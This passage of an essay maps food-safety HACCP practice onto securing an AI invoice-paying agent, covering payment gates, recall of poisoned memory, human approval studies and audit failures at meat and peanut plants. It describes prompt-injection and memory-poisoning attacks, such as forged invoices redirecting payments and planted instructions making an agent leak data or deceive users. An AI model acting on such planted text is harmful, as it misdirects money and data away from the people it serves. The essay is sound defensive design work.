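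The company's payment gate checks every payment before it leaves, so monitoring can be continuous. The gate should log both the account number the agent proposed and the approved one, not just "OK". FSIS requires workers to write down the exact temperature, which can reveal a problem before it becomes a deviation (a failure to meet a critical limit). A plant with a limit of 155°F may aim for 160°F and treat 157°F as a warning. Supplier approvals expire after 12 months, so the company could likewise ask suppliers to reconfirm their accounts after 11.

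The log has to come from the gate and the tools, because a model that has been fooled may wrongly report that it paid Harlow. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) lists what the company's coding agent, Codex, can log: users' prompts, approval decisions, tool results, and the network connections that the software allowed or blocked. An ordinary security log might show only that a file changed, but the prompts and approvals help staff work out whether the user wanted that change.

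Someone also has to be responsible for acting on the log. NACMCF asks for trained, unbiased people who report a broken limit immediately. FSIS advises identifying them in the plan by job title so that a substitute can step in, and the company could name who holds the role on each day's rota. A clerk under pressure to clear overdue invoices would be a poor choice because, like the deer hunters, they might be biased.

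Reading the retort's thermometer is monitoring, while testing its accuracy is verification. For the company, reading the gate's log is monitoring, and sending a fake payment to check that the gate blocks it is verification. If the fake payment gets through, the company has to recheck every payment since the gate last passed this test.

### Writing the response in advance

NACMCF's guidelines require a plant taking corrective action to find and correct the cause, decide what happens to the affected food, and record what it did. After a temperature drop in a retort, for example, the plant might repair a steam valve, destroy the held batch and file a report on both. US regulations also require measures to stop the problem from recurring.

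The plan has to list these actions in advance, along with who will carry them out. Otherwise a supervisor with a truck waiting may have to decide on the spot whether slightly undercooked soup is safe to ship.

The table shows what the invoice company might write for its three critical control points.

| Critical control point | What to log | Deviation | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule a payment | Proposed and approved account numbers, date of last confirmation, amount, purchase order, invoice number | Any payment that breaks a limit, even if the gate holds it | Hold the payment, or ask the bank to freeze or return it |
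| Change bank details | Old and new account numbers, who called the supplier, which phone number they used and how long it had been on file | A change without a confirmed call, or a call to a recently added number | Restore the old account and hold all payments to that supplier |
| Send an email | Recipients, full text, the records used and their labels | A recipient who may not read one of the records, or a link or image that the model added | Block the email, or tell the people whose information it revealed |

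Many held payments will have ordinary causes, such as a missing purchase order, and a clerk can fix these while the agent carries on. A wrong account number is more serious because the model may be working from a forged document. The company's plan for that case could run as follows:

1. Stop the run and save a copy of everything it read and did. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) recommends isolating the suspect material and recording what came from it before deleting anything, because deletion can destroy the evidence.
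2. Discard the contaminated context. Telling the model to ignore the white line would leave the line in its stream, so the next run has to start without it.
3. Revoke the credentials that the run was using.
4. Freeze the payment, or try to reverse it if it has left.
5. Find every other run and every memory entry that read the same document.

Staff then look for the cause. For example, the agent may have taken the account number from the invoice even though it was instructed to use the one in the supplier's record. Staff correct the problem and record both its cause and what happened to each payment.

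Coding agents often continue after a blocked action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes software that refuses a dangerous command and tells the model to find a safer way. The software stops the session only after three refusals in a row or 20 in total. Continuing makes sense for a programming job that has been running for hours, particularly if the model was merely overeager. An invoice run is short, so the company loses little by discarding it.

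US regulations also cover deviations that the plan did not foresee. The plant holds the food, reviews whether it is acceptable, and reassesses the plan. The invoice company would face such a deviation if Harlow called to say it hadn't been paid, even though the log showed that every payment had met its limits.

### Lot codes and recall

NACMCF says all raw materials and products should carry lot codes, so that a plant can trace a bad ingredient and recall the food made with it. Good records can also keep a recall small because, as FSIS notes, they may show that only a fraction of the suspected product is affected.

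An agent needs something similar because it may use one document in many runs. Suppose the forged invoice arrives on Monday and the gate holds the payment, but the agent has already written in its memory that Harlow prefers its new account. Staff delete the invoice, but on Wednesday the agent reads the note in another run and emails the forger's account number to a colleague who pays some bills by hand. *MemSecBench* (2026), a set of 310 tests of agents' memory, includes a very similar case, in which an agent reviews a malicious document and stores its instruction as a supplier preference. Every tested combination of agent software and model was vulnerable to attacks through memory.

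Deleting the note may not be enough either. According to *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026), copies of a memory can survive in conversation logs, summaries, search indexes and stores that several agents share.

The company could give each incoming document a code and attach that code to everything the agent produces after reading it, including notes, emails, payments and changes to records. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni et al., 2026) applies a similar rule to files, even when the software can't tell which inputs mattered. To recall Monday's invoice, staff would find everything marked with its code, then find every run that had read any of it, and repeat the search with what those runs produced until they found nothing new.

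Staff who follow this rule will sometimes recall more than necessary, for example when a note draws on 20 documents and only one was forged. They can also miss a second copy of the forgery that arrived separately under its own code, so they should search for the sender and the account number too.

Some evidence suggests that tracing by source works better than looking for suspicious text. *memorywire* (2026), which proposes a standard format for agents' memories, reports a test with 30 malicious entries in a memory store. The score rewarded removing them, keeping the useful entries and preventing the bad ones from coming back. Doing nothing and wiping the whole store both scored 0. Deleting everything from untrusted sources scored 0.64, the best of seven methods, while software that looked for suspicious content scored 0.036. The malicious entries were plausible false statements, which that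 software was not designed to find. The winning method relied on memorywire's own source labels, so an independent test would be more convincing.

Few agents have anything like a recall system. *Always-On Agents* (2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions. Only 27 offered any way to return to an earlier state, and none reported how well recovery worked or what resources it used.

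Some actions can't be recalled. Once the agent has emailed Brandt's prices to Harlow, the company can only tell Brandt what happened. A bank may be unable to return money that a forger has already withdrawn.

Meat plants must review a batch's records before shipping it, and the reviewer should preferably be someone who did not write them. The company could do the same with payments by releasing them once a day, after a second person has checked the log. This would cost almost nothing, because most invoices allow days or weeks to pay.

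### False alarms

The company's filter at S2 will also raise alarms, most of them false even if the filter is good. Suppose a large company's agents read 10,000 documents a day, one of which is malicious. The filter catches 95 percent of malicious documents and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones.

- False alarms per day: 9,999 × 0.01 ≈ 100
- Real alarms per day: 1 × 0.95 = 0.95
- Share of alarms that are real: 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 99.99) ≈ 0.9 percent

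If each alarm takes three minutes to check, reviewing them all takes about five hours a day. Because 99 percent of the alarms would be false, it would be hard to keep reading them carefully. The filter would also miss one malicious document every 20 days on average.

Even if the filter caught every malicious document, still only about 1 percent of alarms would be real. Reducing the false-alarm rate helps much more: at 0.01 percent, there would be about one false alarm a day, and nearly half of all alarms would be real.

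Anthropic reduced false alarms by checking tool calls in two stages. A fast classifier examined 10,000 real tool calls from Anthropic employees and wrongly flagged 8.5 percent of the harmless ones. A slower second check of the flagged calls reduced this to 0.4 percent. But the share of dangerous actions that got through rose from 6.6 to 17 percent, based on only 52 real cases.

At the original rates, a smaller company that receives 200 documents a day would have only about two false alarms a day, and a clerk could read both carefully. But the clerk would still see roughly 100 false alarms for each real one, and the real ones would arrive about seven weeks apart.

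An attacker could exploit this by sending clumsy forgeries until the staff stopped paying attention. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to wear out human reviewers.

Staff can resolve a payment held at the gate more easily than a flagged document, because they can call Harlow to check it. They could therefore check held payments the same day and review a log of the filter's alarms once a week.

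### Whether people notice bad requests

Many agents ask a person to approve risky actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approved 97 percent of these requests. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. Experiments with requests that people should refuse are more informative.

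Anthropic had a research vendor pay 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks. Partway through, the software replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of them malicious. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for.

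| Study | What people saw | Bad requests approved (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | An ordinary request to run a command | 86.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues | A short description of the action | 55.0 |
| Hossain and colleagues | The user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | The same facts, with the overall effect stated in one place | 24.2 |
| Yan | A request for every action | 40.3 |
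| Yan | Requests only where the person's own rules said "ask" | 66.8 |

The people in these experiments had no money or data of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than at work. Some of Yan's bad requests were fairly innocent. For example, almost everyone let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight. Excluding that action lowers the rate for people who saw every request from 40 to about 32 percent.

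In one of Hossain and colleagues' examples, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals, but a planted instruction makes the agent copy the raw invoice data into the report. The final request is to send an ordinary-looking file to an approved recipient, so a person who sees only that request has no reason to refuse. Giving people more information helped, but it raised the typical decision time from 16 to 33 seconds, and they approved slightly fewer legitimate requests. Stating the overall effect may have helped further, but the difference could have been due to chance.

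People are also poor at noticing when an agent has been turned against them. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people did realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, with the help of a compromised agent. Only 8.6 percent noticed the deception. The most effective warnings interrupted the person's work and were easy to check.

### What developers changed

Frequent requests for approval also lead people to turn them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files, and in 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking. Anthropic found that nearly half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written rules that let the agent run practically any command.

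In April 2026, OpenAI introduced Auto-review, in which a second agent handles most of the approval requests that would have gone to the user. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Codex carried out 9,280 of them within its sandbox. The second agent reviewed the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of those, and the remaining three reached a person.

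In August Anthropic made a similar system, auto mode, the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its plans, and in October it announced the same change for most Claude apps. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode had blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands, while the testers had blocked 13.6 percent. That gap is too large to dismiss just because both companies benefit when their agents work longer without interruption.

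Neither company treats automatic review as a guarantee. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers sometimes misled Auto-review into approving commands, and Anthropic still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

The invoice company couldn't replace its payment gate with a reviewer like Anthropic's. Anthropic hides tool results from its reviewer to protect it from planted instructions, so the reviewer often can't trace the source of a detail that the user never mentioned. It would receive the account number for a payment but couldn't determine whether the number came from Harlow's record or from the forged invoice.

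### Approval at a few irreversible steps

The usual argument for keeping human approval is that people will read requests carefully if they get only a few. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a reviewer who gets five requests a day with one who gets 500 and argues that the first is safer, because the second will start approving without reading. Microsoft has argued similarly to the US government for sending people only high-impact or uncertain actions. Anthropic's data somewhat support this. Users rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presented but only 3 percent of requests for single actions. The testers caught about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 requests.

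However, 17 percent is very low, and people in the other two experiments made many mistakes with no more than 18 requests. Keeping requests few may be necessary for careful review, but it isn't enough. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed and surveyed software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* and found that scrutiny also depended on trust and time pressure, among other things. They warn developers not to treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, since it may only reflect fatigue.

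The invoice company should therefore ask for human approval when an action is hard to reverse and the clerk approving it can get information that the agent's screen does not show. Changing a supplier's bank details meets both conditions. It might happen 40 times a year, and the clerk has to call the supplier, who knows the correct details. A clerk who only compared the request with the invoice on screen would see the forger's account number in both places.

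Held payments should not have an "approve anyway" button. To release one, the clerk would have to fix whatever broke the limit, for example by getting the missing purchase order or having a colleague confirm the account by phone. The forger wouldn't get paid even if the clerk did this out of habit, without suspecting anything.

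## Verification, records and how plans became paperwork

The payment gate and the phone calls to suppliers protect the company only if the gate works as designed and staff actually make the calls. HACCP's sixth principle, verification, covers the checks that would reveal a broken gate or a call that staff recorded but never made. The seventh, record-keeping, supplies much of the evidence for those checks. Both have at times failed in the food industry, where several businesses passed an inspection or audit not long before their food killed people.

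### What verification includes

Verification starts with a supervisor reviewing the records for broken limits and missing entries. Someone also watches the work, because a temperature chart can't show whether a worker put the probe into the thickest patty. A person who did not write the plan examines all of it. The plant reassesses the plan at least once a year and whenever the process changes.

The USDA Office of Inspector General's *Implementation of the Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point System* (2000) reproduces a model plan for raw ground meat that adds a test of the equipment. Grinders shed bits of metal, so the plant installs magnets to catch them, and the critical limit allows no particle larger than 1/32 of an inch. Maintenance staff monitor the magnets every two hours. Twice a shift, quality staff verify that the magnets work by running a sample with metal planted in it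 past them. The invoice company tests its gate in the same way when it sends a fake payment.

### A butcher's plan in South Wales

In September 2005, children in South Wales began arriving at hospital with bloody diarrhea, caused by *E. coli* O157. Hugh Pennington, the University of Aberdeen professor who chaired the public inquiry, counts 118 confirmed and 39 probable cases, most of them schoolchildren, in *E. coli O157 outbreaks in the United Kingdom* (2014). Thirty-one patients went into hospital, and a five-year-old boy, Mason Jones, died.

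The children had eaten cooked, sliced meat from John Tudor and Son, a butcher's in Bridgend that supplied school meals in four council areas. Investigators found closely matching bacteria in the patients, leftover meat from five schools, a raw joint at the butcher's premises, and dung from a farm that supplied his abattoir.

The business had the HACCP plan that the law required. Powell's *E.coli butcher lied about his hygiene awards* reports testimony that the owner, William Tudor, claimed in the plan to have completely separate areas for raw and cooked meat. His staff actually used the same equipment for both, including a single vacuum-packing machine. Cooking kills *E. coli*, but a machine that has just packed raw meat can put the bacteria back on cooked ham, which schools then serve cold.

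Any of the usual checks could have exposed this, most obviously a check of the records. A forensic scientist showed that staff had written the temperature logs in batches instead of day by day. The longest stretch in one person's handwriting and one ink ran from July 28, 2004 to February 2, 2005, both inspection dates. In January 2005 Tudor could not produce the logs and told inspectors that they had been "taken home for updating". One inspector had noticed the uniform handwriting and pen color in April 2001 and wondered in her notes whether some records were fake, but her successors did not follow it up. Food Manufacture's *Food inspection failures allowed Wales E.coli outbreak* (2009) quotes Pennington's explanation that inspectors had no way to alert one another to concerns for later visits.

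Inspectors also watched the work, and one who visited five times in 2005 knew about the shared packing machine. She told the inquiry that she took the manager's account of how staff would clean it at "face value", according to the food-safety site barfblog. Staff usually cleaned the machinery with a product for washing trucks. The Food Standards Agency's 2009 *FSA Local Authority Letter (EN/E/09/026)* confirmed that no specific rule banned sharing a machine, although businesses had to clean their equipment effectively. An inspector therefore had to judge whether the cleaning was good enough.

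Someone could have found faults in the plan without leaving the office. For some products it gave a cooling rate that, in Pennington's words, "flouted the laws of physics". It also left out the processing of cooked meat bought from other firms, a major part of the business, which a proper reassessment would have revealed. Most of the staff had never seen the plan. Yet the council renewed its approval of the business with a butcher's license six weeks before the outbreak began.

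The abattoir, run by Tudor's cousin, scored 11 out of 100 for hygiene in 1994, the lowest score ever recorded in Great Britain, and the government ignored advice to revoke its license. The abattoir should have had a HACCP plan from 2003 but had not put one into practice by 2005.

Tudor pleaded guilty to seven food-safety offenses and went to prison for 12 months. Pennington put the blame squarely on him. An inspector dealing with a determined liar deserves some sympathy, but could easily have checked the false claim about separate areas by walking through the building.

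The outbreak was discouraging because HACCP was supposed to have prevented it. In 1996 meat from a butcher in central Scotland had caused 503 cases of *E. coli* infection and killed 17 people directly. The butcher kept a clean shop, but his staff wiped the surfaces with a washing-up liquid that they wrongly believed killed bacteria. Pennington led the review of that outbreak too, and recommended HACCP for every food business to correct this kind of ignorance. Nine years later, Tudor had the required plan and used it to mislead his inspectors.

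Pennington's inquiry made 24 recommendations, 15 of them on HACCP and related matters. Marler Clark's *UK Issues Report of Official Inquiry On 2005 E Coli Outbreak* lists unannounced inspections and independent audits of firms that supply high-risk food to public bodies among the recommendations. The Food Standards Agency (2019) found that councils in Wales had made the recommendations part of their normal practice. Pennington later stressed an inspector's experience and intuition, which a checklist can't replace.

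### Fewer control points, less oversight

The American audits found similar weaknesses but no single culprit. In 1999 the USDA Office of Inspector General visited 15 meat and poultry plants in eight states and examined 57 of their plans. Fourteen of the plants had at least one incomplete plan. One plant, which had twice failed its salmonella tests, had eight plans with no critical control points. One of the eight was for pork sausage, for which the government's model plan had six.

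Federal inspectors monitored only the controls listed in a plant's plan, so a plant could reduce oversight by listing fewer. One plant identified six critical control points before the HACCP rule took effect and cut them to one afterward. Staff still carried out the other five controls, so the food was probably just as safe at first. But if staff had later dropped one of those five, no inspector would have been checking it.

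Many plans contained little that a worker could use. At one plant, the corrective actions for 24 of 27 control points repeated general wording from the federal regulations, such as "Identify and eliminate the cause of the deviation." A worker holding a tray of warm meat would not learn from this whether to chill it, cook it or throw it away. Another plant relied on operating procedures to control bacteria in storage, but nobody had written the procedures yet.

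The auditors saw no flagrant hygiene violations and thought the controls in use generally met the requirements. They chose the plants by judgment and deliberately included some with known problems, so the results can't be generalized to the whole industry. Much of what they found was poor documentation of adequate work. That is less alarming than Tudor's case, but it means an inspector could not have told good plants from bad ones by reading their plans.

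The auditors wanted inspectors to approve each plant's control points. FSIS refused, arguing that this would weaken HACCP because the plant has to take responsibility for its own safety. The auditors replied that an inspector who reads a plan and finds the control points sufficient has in effect already approved them. Both sides had a point, because a plant's staff may stop thinking about hazards if they wait for an inspector to design their plan, but can leave out whatever is inconvenient if nobody challenges it.

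Two years later the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, looked at the inspectors. The table gives the main results from its report, *Meat and Poultry* (2002).

| Plants examined | Finding |
|---|---|
| 47 plants that FSIS reviewed in depth because of serious concerns | 44 had significant violations in their plans |
| The same 47 | 42 had an incomplete hazard analysis |
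| The same 47 | 35 had not adequately identified their critical control points |
| The same 47 | 15 had not listed the very pathogen that led to the review |
| Random samples in three districts | Inspectors had failed to record basic deficiencies at about 91 percent of plants |
| All 5,057 plants, in fiscal year 2001 | Inspectors recorded no HACCP violations at 55 percent |

The 47 plants were troubled, so the first four rows are weak evidence about a typical plant. The last two rows are more worrying. FSIS officials were surprised that so many plants had gone a year without a recorded violation, and one said that there are no perfect plants. At ten of the plants where the in-depth reviews found serious problems in carrying out the plan, inspectors had recorded no violations in the previous 12 months. The agency couldn't tell whether a clean record meant that a plant was safe or that nobody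 had looked properly.

FSIS did not expect its inspectors to judge whether a plan was scientifically sound, because most lacked the training. It had begun hiring specialists who could, but an official in California estimated that the two in his district would need at least four years to cover all the plants there.

### A "superior" peanut plant

Many food companies also hire private auditors, usually because a large customer requires it. In March 2008 an auditor from AIB International rated a Peanut Corporation of America plant in Georgia "superior". Less than a year later, salmonella from the company's peanut products had sickened 691 people and killed nine. Federal investigators then found that the company's own tests had detected salmonella as early as June 2007.

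*Audits and inspections are never enough* (Powell, Erdozain and colleagues, 2013) uses this case to explain what audits can miss. The company knew when the auditor was coming. The auditor was an expert in fresh produce and did not know that peanuts could carry salmonella. He could examine only the documents the company gave him. State inspectors also found only minor problems.

Food companies usually make suppliers pay for their own audits, so a supplier that gets a bad result may hire a different auditor next time. Suppliers also tend to choose the cheapest auditor, who often spends the least time in the plant. An auditor who finds something serious has no power to close the plant and no duty to tell the government, and the customer may not read the report closely.

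Powell and colleagues found no studies that compared audit scores with outbreaks at food producers. They cite a study of more than 160,000 restaurant inspections in Tennessee, which found no difference in scores between restaurants linked to outbreaks and the rest. Restaurant inspections differ from factory audits, but both rely on one person's observations during a short visit.

An auditor's job is to compare a plant with a written standard on a particular day, on the assumption that the company's records are genuine. Catching fraud takes other methods, such as surprise visits and laboratory tests. Defenders of auditors therefore usually say that customers expect too much of them. That is a reasonable defense of the individual auditor, but it doesn't help a customer who treated "superior" as a promise that the peanut butter was safe. Powell and colleagues describe that misunderstanding as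 common. They also note that some customers who sent their own auditors to the Peanut Corporation did find problems. Those customers had good reason to look carefully because they were going to put the peanuts in their own products.

Powell and colleagues place most of their hope in "food safety culture", meaning values shared throughout a company that lead people to reduce risks when nobody is inspecting. Workers at the peanut plant called it "a dump" but did not report their concerns to officials until people had died. An expert told the inquiry that making and saving money came first at Tudor's business.

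The evidence for this is suggestive at best. Researchers who start from an outbreak will usually find something wrong with the company's culture, but they don't see the careless companies that were lucky enough to avoid one. Maple Leaf Foods, a Canadian company whose sliced meats killed 22 people in 2008, kept all the required records, trained its staff and took more than 3,000 environmental samples a year at the plant. Some of these tested positive for *Listeria* in the months before the outbreak, but the company treated each result separately and missed the pattern. An official review blamed a lack of focus on safety among senior managers. That may be right, though this lack of focus would have been hard to measure in advance.

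In a 2010 trial, the beef company JBS installed cameras at a pilot plant and had outside auditors watch the footage. Within days more workers were following procedures, and compliance then stayed above 99 percent. The trial did not measure contamination or illness, but it suggests that frequent observation with quick feedback can improve compliance in a way that an annual visit can't.

### Sixty-nine reports at Boar's Head

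In 2024 *Listeria* in liverwurst from a Boar's Head plant in Jarratt, Virginia, sickened 61 people in 19 states, and ten died, according to Meat+Poultry's *USDA reports Boar’s Head plant with ‘inadequate sanitation practices’* (2025). Unlike at Tudor's, the inspectors had seen the problems and recorded them in 69 noncompliance reports, which described insects, mildew and mold, according to Audacy's *'Inadequate sanitation practices' at Boar's Head contributed to deadly listeria outbreak*. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reported that the plant had also undergone a rigorous federal safety assessment in the fall of 2022.

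FSIS's *Review of the Boar's Head Listeria monocytogenes Outbreak* (2025) named inadequate sanitation as a notable contributing factor. Inspectors had found old meat and fat on equipment, condensation dripping onto exposed food, and broken flooring. *Food Safety and Inspection Service reports on Boar's Head investigation* (Beach, 2025) quotes the agency's conclusion that the records showed "a pattern of conditions" that raised the risk of *Listeria*.

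Boar's Head said that staff had "immediately remediated" the problems that inspectors reported. That could be true of every report and the problems could still recur, because a worker who wipes up a puddle corrects the violation without fixing the leak. The inspector general had described the same failure in 2000, when a third of one plant's 102 deficiency notices concerned the same kind of fecal contamination. FSIS had not set a number of repeat violations after which a plant had to do something different.

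State officials had inspected the Jarratt plant on the federal government's behalf. When Boar's Head prepared to reopen it in August 2025, FSIS took over the inspections and planned 90 days of closer monitoring, according to *USDA Taking Over Boar's Head Inspections From State Officials* (Henderson, 2025).

### The same pressures on agent security

None of these failures depends on anything peculiar to meat. A company that buys or runs an AI agent could repeat each of them.

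If the invoice company's managers judge the agent's safety by whether it follows its plan, the quickest way to improve the result is to shorten the plan, as some meat plants did. The person who runs the agent could remove the email check from the list of critical control points, and the next reviewer would find fewer failures. A reviewer should therefore ask what harm each of the agent's tools could do before reading the plan.

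Questionnaires for software vendors have a related weakness. A vendor asked "Do you screen inputs for prompt injection?" could honestly answer yes even if it used the Meta filter that missed most of the attacks in Choi and colleagues' tests. The company would learn more by asking what share of attacks succeeded, what the attackers knew, how many attempts they had, and whether the company can run the test itself.

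Companies would be as tempted to copy plans for agents as they are for sausage. The invoice agent's plan doesn't cover malicious tool descriptions because the company wrote its own tools. If another company copied that plan for an agent with outside tools, it would have a serious gap. Similarly, a company could install Microsoft's FIDES, keep its default of trusting unlabeled tools and never label its own. It could then truthfully report that it used information-flow control while getting little protection from it.

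The same conflict of interest would arise whenever a vendor pays for a security certificate for its own product. Developers also tend to test their own work too gently. Most of the defenses that Nasr and colleagues broke had done very well in their developers' own tests. The developers need not have been dishonest, since they could have chosen attacks that their defenses were good at stopping. The invoice company should run its own tests of the product, as the peanut buyers did, using the kinds of invoices it handles.

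A single audit may become outdated even faster for an agent than for a food plant. For example, a certificate for Gemini 4 Argon based on attacks by older models would have become outdated once attackers could use Gemini 4 Argon itself, even though nobody had changed the model.

### What automatic records can prevent

Software has one large advantage over a butcher's clipboard, which is that it can record every action as it happens. To make the log hard to rewrite, the company can chain its entries together. For each entry the software calculates a fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data:

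fingerprint of entry *n* = H(entry *n*, fingerprint of entry *n* − 1)

H is a standard function, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second input that gives the same result. If someone changes an entry from January, its fingerprint no longer matches, and neither does any later one. A person with full control of the log could recalculate them all, so the company should send the latest fingerprint to its outside accountant every evening. Tudor's method of filling in six months of records at once would then fail.

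The company can also replay decisions. The payment gate is ordinary software, so the same proposed payment, approved accounts and purchase orders will always produce the same decision. If the company saves these inputs, an outsider can pick any day last year and check whether the gate decided correctly. This largely solves the problem of an auditor seeing only one day. Replaying the model is less exact, because its answers can vary between runs and the web pages it read may have changed. The company would have to save the pages and run each case several times, which gives a success rate instead of a definite answer.

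These methods leave some of the food industry's worst failures untouched, as the table shows.

| Failure in food | What logs and replay could do for the agent | What would still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Tudor's staff filled in records months late | Chained entries would expose later changes | A clerk who promptly records a phone call that he never made |
| The plan did not match the premises | Software could compare the tools the agent calls with those in the plan | A hazard that nobody listed, in a tool that everyone knows about |
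| The peanut company knew when the auditor was coming | An outsider could replay any day's payments | A payment made outside the gate, which leaves no entry |
| The peanut auditor did not know about salmonella | Other experts could rerun and extend his tests | A kind of attack that none of them thought of |
| Maple Leaf missed a pattern in its test results | Software could count repeated deviations | A pattern across events that look unrelated |
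| Inspectors reported Boar's Head 69 times | Software could stop payments after a set number of repeats | A manager who raises the number |

Some of the gaps in the last column are easy to fix. The phone system keeps its own list of calls, so a reviewer can check it for the call the clerk recorded. The bank statement includes every payment, whether or not it went through the gate. In both cases the company compares its own record with one that the person under review can't easily change. But a reviewer can't use a log to find a hazard missing from the plan, and a manager can still ignore bad news.

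### A verification schedule for the invoice agent

The routine checks below combine the planted metal, the surprise visit and the customer's own audit. The intervals between checks are judgments, and the company should shorten them if a check often fails.

| How often | What to check | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Every day | Send the payment gate and the email check one fake request for each limit, such as a wrong account or an expired approval | Software, which reports to the person on the rota |
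| Every day | Match each payment on the bank statement to an entry in the gate's log | A clerk who does not release held payments |
| Every week | Read the log of deviations and corrective actions, and count repeats | A manager who does not run the agent |
| Every month | Ask a sample of suppliers whether they received what the log says the agent paid | The same manager |
| Every month | Compare every recorded confirmation call with the phone system's list | The same manager |
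| Every three months, unannounced | Email a forged invoice to the live agent, and watch what the agent and the staff do | Someone outside the accounts department |
| Every year | Review the agent first and the plan second, then replay payments from days the reviewer picks | An outsider chosen by someone other than the person who runs the agent |

The fake payments should name an account the company owns, so a failed test loses no money. If a fake payment goes through, payments stop until staff have repaired the gate and checked every payment since the previous day's test.

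The plan also needs reassessment when something changes, without waiting for the next date in the calendar.

| Trigger | What to do before the agent resumes normal work |
|---|---|
| A new model, or a vendor that starts passing some requests to a different one | Run a saved set of genuine and forged invoices several times each, and compare the tool calls with the old model's |
| A new tool, or a new description of an old one | Redo the hazard analysis for everything that could flow into or out of the tool |
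| A new source of text, including a new kind of memory | Send test invoices through the live agent and correct the flow diagram |
| A change to the gate, the payment system or the supplier database | Repeat all of the gate's tests |
| The release of a much stronger AI model that attackers can use | Retest the filter and the agent's model |
| A payment to the wrong account, or the same deviation twice in a month | Treat the plan as inadequate until someone finds the cause |

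Adding a sixth tool raises the number of ordered pairs of tools from 25 to 36, so the team has 11 new flows to consider. A new model causes less trouble for the payment gate, which never relies on the model's judgment, but the new model may use the other tools in ways nobody has seen before.

Boar's Head and its inspectors lacked the last trigger. Two similar deviations in a month may be a coincidence, and stopping to investigate will sometimes delay payments needlessly. The company should therefore decide in advance who can order that stop, and choose someone who isn't judged on how many invoices the agent pays.
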